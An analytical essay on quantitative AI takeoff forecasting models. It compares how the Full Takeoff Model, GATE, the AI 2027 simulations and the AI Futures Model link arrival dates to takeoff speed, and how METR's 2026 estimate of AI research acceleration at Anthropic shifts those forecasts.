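Davidson found that, when the requirement stays the same, a narrower gap delays full automation but makes takeoff faster. This is compatible with an upward slope across all the runs. Among only the runs with a requirement near 10^36, differences in the gap would push the slope downward, though differences in the speed of progress would push it upward. The plot of all the runs combines many such groups, and the groups with higher requirements tend to have both later arrivals and longer takeoffs.

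Rerunning the Full Takeoff Model with current inputs would update the plot's outdated dates and also change its shape, because the limits for rejecting draws would have to rise to reflect what AI can now do. Filtering the old runs using data from 2026 would also change the shape.

### What a spread of GATE runs might look like

*GATE* calculates one path at a time from the inputs its user chooses. Its uncertainty option models investors who are unsure how much compute automation requires and who revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. *GATE*'s designers expect such investors to be more cautious, which would slow investment and automation. The option therefore changes the path but does not produce a range of arrival dates and takeoff durations.

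Users could produce a joint distribution themselves by drawing inputs from the ranges that Epoch AI considers plausible. As a rough illustration, we combine the ends of its ranges for the compute requirement and for the gap as a fraction of the remaining distance. We use the toy model's speeds of one order of magnitude a year before the gap and 2.5 inside it.

| Compute for full automation | Gap as a share of the distance | Years until full automation | Takeoff duration in years |
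|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 10^33 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 10^41 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| 10^41 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

Across the four runs, the correlation between arrival and duration is about 0.27. But in each pair of runs with the same requirement, the one that arrives earlier has the slower takeoff. A user who was sure of the requirement and unsure only about the gap would get a negative correlation from the same model.

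The real *GATE* might give a stronger positive correlation than this, because its planner looks ahead at the returns when deciding how much to invest, and would probably invest sooner if automation were easier. The planner's choices could therefore produce a correlation between the requirement and investment, which Davidson had to assign. Someone would have to run the model many times to measure its strength.

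### Two separate simulations for AI 2027

*AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* (Jurkovic and Lifland) contains the code behind the AI 2027 forecasts as two separate programs, each with its own input file. Runs of the timelines program are not paired with runs of the takeoff program, so the forecasts have no joint distribution.

This means that working out the chance of superintelligence by a given date requires an extra assumption. Suppose the superhuman coder is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2027 or 2032, and takeoff is equally likely to last one year or five.

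| How the dates and takeoffs pair up | Possible dates for superintelligence | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Early coder with fast takeoff | 2028, 2037 | 50% |
| At random | 2028, 2032, 2033, 2037 | 25% |
| Early coder with slow takeoff | 2032, 2033 | 0% |

All three rows have the same chance of an early coder and the same chance of a fast takeoff. Anyone who draws a date from one program and a duration from the other is assuming the middle row, perhaps without realising it.

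Separate draws can also produce contradictory runs. Both programs require an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. If a user draws the speed-up separately for each, some combined runs will have AI that helps a great deal just before it becomes a superhuman coder and much less just afterwards. But Jurkovic and Lifland ran out of time to include uncertainty about these speed-ups in the takeoff program, so the speed-ups there never varied. Uncertainty about them therefore couldn't have linked the early arrival of superhuman coders to fast takeoffs, even if someone had joined the two programs.

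The *AI 2027* scenario doesn't show how the timelines and takeoff forecasts are linked either. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were later. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that changing the scenario's overall dates or speed would have taken a lot of work. He said the two forecasts otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. The combination of AGI in 2027 and about a year from automated coding to superintelligence was therefore the team's judgement, and neither program shows how likely that combination was.

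### Runs with an early superhuman coder

The AI Futures Model simulates arrival and takeoff in the same run, so the AI Futures Project could select the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027 and examine their takeoffs. The table below gives the results for the December 2025 version with Lifland's settings. The ratio is the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. It counts improvements in research taste but not extra chips or better coding.

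In AI 2027's takeoff model, the median ratio was about 0.7. (It varied between 0.64 and 0.78, because the model used two different values for software returns.)

| Runs of the AI Futures Model | Ratio below 1 | Ratio below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 38% | 17% |
| Runs with a superhuman coder in 2027 | not published | 35% |

Few runs were as aggressive as AI 2027's median because Lifland's median settings give a ratio of about 1.2. For the ratio to fall to 0.7, either taste would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast with effective compute, or β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, would have to be about 60% lower.

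Runs with a ratio below 0.7 were about 2.6 times as likely as other runs to have a superhuman coder in 2027. But 65% of the runs with a superhuman coder that year accelerated less sharply than AI 2027's median.

These figures suggest a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, assuming that the superhuman coder's arrival date and the ratio both follow bell curves on a suitable scale. If about a tenth of runs had a superhuman coder by 2027, a correlation of about 0.3 would raise the share from 17% to 35%. If a fifth of runs did, the same rise would require a correlation of about 0.4. A moderate correlation like this still allows many runs in which an early coder is followed by a slow takeoff or a late coder by a fast one.

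The length of takeoff depends on more than the ratio. In Lifland's results, 43% of runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, but only 38% had a ratio below 1. At least 5% of runs must therefore have had a takeoff that short without a ratio below 1, helped by more chips or better coding.

### Why the share doubles

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the higher share in runs with an early coder. Some inputs, such as how quickly software improvements get harder to find, affect automation both before and after the coder arrives. The project also assigned a correlation between progress in coding and progress in research taste. We can't tell from the published figures how much each reason contributes, but the project could find out by rerunning the model without the assigned correlation, keeping each input's range the same. If the share among runs with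 a coder in 2027 fell from 35% to 25%, for instance, the correlation would account for 10 of the 18 percentage points above the overall share. If it stayed near 35%, nearly all of the link would come from those shared inputs.

Even this test wouldn't divide the effect perfectly between the two causes, because they can reinforce each other. Fast-improving taste may matter much more in a run where improvements also stay easy to find. If the modellers fixed the shared inputs at their medians first and then removed the assigned correlation, they might get a different division.

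The assigned correlation is the forecasters' own judgement about AI. They may be right that a method that makes AI better at coding will usually improve its research taste too. But the 35% figure isn't independent evidence for that view, because they had already built that assumption into the model.

Slower growth in computing power after 2030 lengthens late takeoffs in the full simulation, but it can't explain the 35% figure, because the ratio doesn't include extra chips. The coder's date could therefore be more strongly linked to the number of years until superintelligence than to the ratio.

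These percentages come from a version of the model that the project has since changed. The coding-uplift and revenue methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* could strengthen the correlation if they narrow the wide range of dates caused by uncertainty about time horizons. As in the toy model, uncertainty about the distance to automation makes the link between arrival and takeoff harder to see.

### Adjusting the two forecasts separately

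A forecaster who adjusts a model's dates and its takeoff durations separately no longer has a joint distribution. Davidson's own takeoff forecast has a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years, compared with 0.8 and 12.5 in his simulation. He generally made takeoff somewhat slower to allow for practical delays, but added about ten percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year. He didn't say which arrival dates he would pair with these faster and slower takeoffs.

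In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected the Automated Coder to arrive later, and takeoff to be faster, than in the model's results with their settings. If they had only given more weight to the model's late runs, as Halstead did the following August, their takeoff forecasts would have become slower, because later arrival goes with slower takeoff in the model. They had separate reasons for each adjustment, including the model's lack of automated chipmaking, so their forecasts can still be consistent. But the 35% figure describes the model's runs, and we can't assume it also describes what either of them believed.

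### How the models compare

| Model | Are dates paired with takeoffs? | Direction | Evidence of strength | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes, in 10,000 runs | Early with fast | Davidson calls the link with the compute requirement strong, but gives no coefficient for dates | Assigned correlations, rejected draws, shared speed of progress, dating arrival at the end of takeoff |
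| *GATE* | No | Depends on which inputs a user varies | None | Compute requirement and the planner's investment |
| AI 2027 | No, two separate programs | Unknown | None | None can operate across the two programs |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Yes | Early with sharply accelerating | 35% of runs with a coder in 2027, against 17% of all runs | Shared effects of automation and an assigned correlation |

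We can't tell whether the correlation is stronger in the Full Takeoff Model or the AI Futures Model, because they measure different things. Davidson compares when takeoff ends with how many years it lasts, while the AI Futures Project compares when an early stage of takeoff occurs with how sharply AI progress accelerates later. Ranking them would require the individual runs from both models, with dates for similar milestones.

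The two models also differ on what mainly links the two forecasts. In the Full Takeoff Model, the main link is how much compute full automation needs. In the AI Futures Model, the compute needed for an Automated Coder mostly affects when takeoff starts, while how sharply progress accelerates depends on research taste and on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Evidence that automation needs less compute than expected should therefore shorten the predicted length of takeoff more for someone who trusts the Full Takeoff Model than for someone who trusts the AI Futures Model.

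The two models' agreement on direction is only weak evidence that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. Both groups assigned correlations that push the results that way, and they didn't work independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave Davidson feedback on his report in 2023, and the AI Futures Model shares his basic approach of treating better software as extra compute and letting AI speed up software research.

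## How one observation moves both forecasts

In both joint models, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, so evidence about one can change the forecast for the other. To measure the change, a forecaster can keep only the simulated runs that match what has happened and base both forecasts on those runs. The AI Futures Project did this in November 2026, after METR estimated how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic.

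### Keeping the runs that match

Suppose a model has produced these eight equally likely runs, which we made up. The speed-up is how many times faster AI progress is with AI's help than without it.

| Benchmark score at the end of 2026 | Speed-up at the end of 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives | Years from SAR to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.7 | 2028 | 1 |
| High | 1.7 | 2029 | 2 |
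| High | 1.2 | 2030 | 3 |
| High | 1.2 | 2031 | 4 |
| Low | 1.7 | 2030 | 1 |
| Low | 1.7 | 2031 | 2 |
| Low | 1.2 | 2034 | 3 |
| Low | 1.2 | 2035 | 4 |

If researchers then measure the speed-up or the benchmark score, we keep the four runs that match.

| Runs kept | Average SAR date | Average takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2031.0 | 2.5 |
| Speed-up of 1.7 | 2029.5 | 1.5 |
| High benchmark score | 2029.5 | 2.5 |

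Both measurements move the forecast arrival of the SAR a year and a half earlier, but only the speed-up shortens the forecast takeoff. A high score in these runs means AI has less progress left to make before the SAR, like a shorter distance L in the toy model. A large speed-up means AI already helps researchers a lot, and in these runs it keeps helping after the SAR arrives.

Real measurements have errors, so it is usually better to weight the runs than to discard some of them. If a true speed-up of 1.7 were three times as likely to produce the researchers' reading as a true speed-up of 1.2, the 1.7 runs would get three times the weight. The average SAR date would then be 2030.25 and the average takeoff would be two years, so each forecast would move half as far as it would if the 1.2 runs were discarded.

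### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up a leading company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study.

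The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

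Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

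Anthropic's private estimate was similar. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

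### Filtering on a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. We get nearly the same number if we attribute 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

Less than three months earlier, the project had published new forecasts from the AI Futures Model, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. When the project kept only the model runs that matched the observation, the median date for the SAR was February 2027, compared with the end of 2028 in Kokotajlo's August forecast.

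The project then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the forecast later because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and were climbing faster, even though a 1.2-fold speed-up in May is evidence that AI was already helping. If the speed-up went from 1.1 to 1.7 in six months, the part above 1 grew sevenfold, and at that rate the speed-up would reach tenfold in another eight months. If it started from 1.2, the part above 1 grew only 3.5-fold, and reaching tenfold would take about another year.

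Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with software research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
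| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software singularity | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The calculation for research taste gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty about its inputs and one that doesn't. The filtered model gives an earlier date partly because it includes further acceleration from automation. Its surviving runs also tend to start with better taste, and in the median case AI already matched the median human researcher in September 2026. The index method gives the December date when it uses employees' estimates of AI's past help, and the July date when it assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier.

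These methods support each other less than one would expect from how many there are. Several rely on data or self-reports from Anthropic, and an error there could make all of those forecasts too early. Most of the methods also forecast only up to the SAR, so their agreement isn't evidence about what happens afterwards.

All of the project's forecasters now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They are also calling for a pause. A successful pause wouldn't prove their forecasts wrong, because the forecasts assume there isn't one.

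We can work out part of their takeoff forecast from their dates. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, and no company had a SAR when they wrote in November 2026. Since TED-AI could also do AI research, they must give at least a 35–65% chance that it follows the SAR within 14 months.

### The revisions before November

The project's forecasts had already moved both ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for full coding automation back another three to five years, largely because AI sped up research less before full automation in its new model.

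The AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision moved the dates earlier. The project had new time-horizon measurements, and Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The August revision added coding uplift and revenue as evidence and made the dates only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

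If METR is right, the December 2025 revision was wrong about how much AI helps before it can do everything, which is what METR measured. To explain the error, Lifland and colleagues considered different input values and changes to the model's structure. One of their leading explanations concerns coding just before the Automated Coder arrives. They also infer that each point on the capabilities index must recently have added more to AI's usefulness than the point before. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

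### When almost every run is discarded

If a model has produced 10,000 runs and fewer than 4% match an observation, fewer than 400 are left. More runs would make the result smoother but not more trustworthy, because the surviving runs have unusual inputs. How common those inputs are depends on where the forecaster drew the edges of each distribution, which is usually the part they thought about least.

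Suppose a speed-up can be unexpectedly large because AI is better at coding or because it has better research taste. If the forecaster was equally unsure about both and their effects add, each will on average account for half of the surprise in the surviving runs. If the forecaster had made the range for taste twice as wide, taste would account for 80% of it, because an input's share is proportional to its variance and doubling the range quadruples the variance. This could change the takeoff forecast a lot, since better taste keeps speeding up research after AI has taken over coding, while the benefit of better coding is limited by the shortage of chips for experiments.

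An unlikely observation can also suggest that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster put 90% on a model under which the observation had a 4% chance, and 10% on a rival explanation under which it had a 40% chance. After seeing it, they should put 53% on the rival. Filtering can't show this shift, because all the runs come from the first model.

Filtering on exactly 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.4. We can treat this range as an 80% interval and combine it with the model's own forecast for November 2026. If that forecast had a median speed-up of 1.25 (a number we made up) and a 4% chance of more than 1.7, combining the two as bell curves on a logarithmic scale gives a best estimate of about 1.4. This could be too low, since METR's researchers may already have allowed for their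 own low expectations when they chose the range. But it shows how much the February 2027 date depends on treating 1.7 as exact.

METR also found that in October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". In a run where AI takes over all research by February, it would usually be doing much of this work by October. Also filtering the runs on this observation should make the forecast later.

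Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He thinks small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically, as happened when the AI Futures Project added the figure for May.

### Whether AI is the cause

A doubling of AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument in three steps. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.)

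1. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra progress. When software normally provides half to two thirds of the growth in effective compute, it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.
2. Research needs chips as well as people. If both matter equally and the supply of chips stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three, which gives four to nine for labour.
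3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that the speed-up for labour is now about tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold. Cotra thinks this fits surprisingly well, though she calls her own figure very uncertain.

Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely accepted METR's findings, now finds speed-ups of this size implausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The calculation assumes that working in parallel is inefficient enough that research speed grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth about 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar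 question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to raise overall progress by 10–12%.

The comparison is useful but probably gives too low a figure for this purpose. OpenAI's question measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already helping researchers, and METR's baseline period began in March 2024, when AI was much weaker. Tadepalli himself expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

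The staff polls are weak evidence too. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, and said well-calibrated answers are hard to get. In a broader survey, METR (2026) found that people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. By February, METR (2026) had found that even its own randomised trials were unreliable, partly because developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to attribute their hours to one task.

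Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which experiment compute growing at twice its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would still leave a speed-up of about 1.6 times to explain. Tadepalli expects chips to matter as much as AI, which would require experiment compute to grow even faster than in this example.

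The cause of an acceleration in AI progress matters more for takeoff than for arrival. A company can speed up progress and bring the SAR closer by moving chips from other uses to experiments, but only until it runs out of chips to move. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it. The AI Futures Model can't represent a shift of chips to experiments well, because it divides the company's chips between uses in fixed proportions.

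Tadepalli also compares Anthropic with Google DeepMind, whose published results on research automation look to him more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Google DeepMind's recent Gemini releases suggest that it has caught up with rivals that had better internal models. He argues that this shouldn't have been possible if help from AI now decided which company was ahead.

The catch-up is only indirect evidence, because it was seen in released models, and Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind. METR studied only Anthropic, so AI could also be speeding up research much more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind.

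The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, but a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone is much less certain. That figure assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which outsiders can't check, and the overall estimate with other developers' models is lower, at 1.4. If we apply the same 80% to that estimate, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, 1.15 to 1.3.

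### Benchmark trends and research speed-ups

Benchmark scores can rise faster without AI doing any research. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, so although it brought many milestones closer, it gave forecasters little evidence about how much AI would speed up further progress by doing AI research.

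In May 2026, the same doubt applied to Anthropic's progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR's finding about training compute has since weakened that explanation. This matters for takeoff because it makes AI's help a more likely cause, although the benchmark scores look the same either way.

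Forecasters sometimes let a benchmark trend change both forecasts by assumption. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They worked out what would happen if that pace continued. The takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This delays the start by about a year and lengthens takeoff from one year to about a year and a half. But the measurements came from before takeoff, and the longer takeoff follows only if the same 65% applies to a period when AI does most of the research. (Lifland and Kokotajlo expected some further delay from slower growth in chips and staff.)

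By July they had raised the figure to about 75%, still behind the scenario. But in November the AI Futures Project calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if AI at a given level of measured ability helps researchers more than the scenario assumed. That would give someone reason to expect a faster takeoff even if their forecast of benchmark scores hadn't changed.

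Even an accurate measurement of the research speed-up would not test every part of takeoff. Tadepalli points out that METR studied AI's progress towards automating AI research, not what an automated researcher could then achieve in other fields. Going from a SAR to TED-AI might require data about law, medicine or engineering that is slow to collect. In the AI Futures Model, the inputs that produce a large speed-up in 2026 also shorten this later stage, so filtering for that speed-up brings TED-AI sooner after the SAR. Someone who thinks data from other fields will be the main obstacle could accept the earlier date for the SAR and barely change their estimate of the time from SAR to TED-AI.
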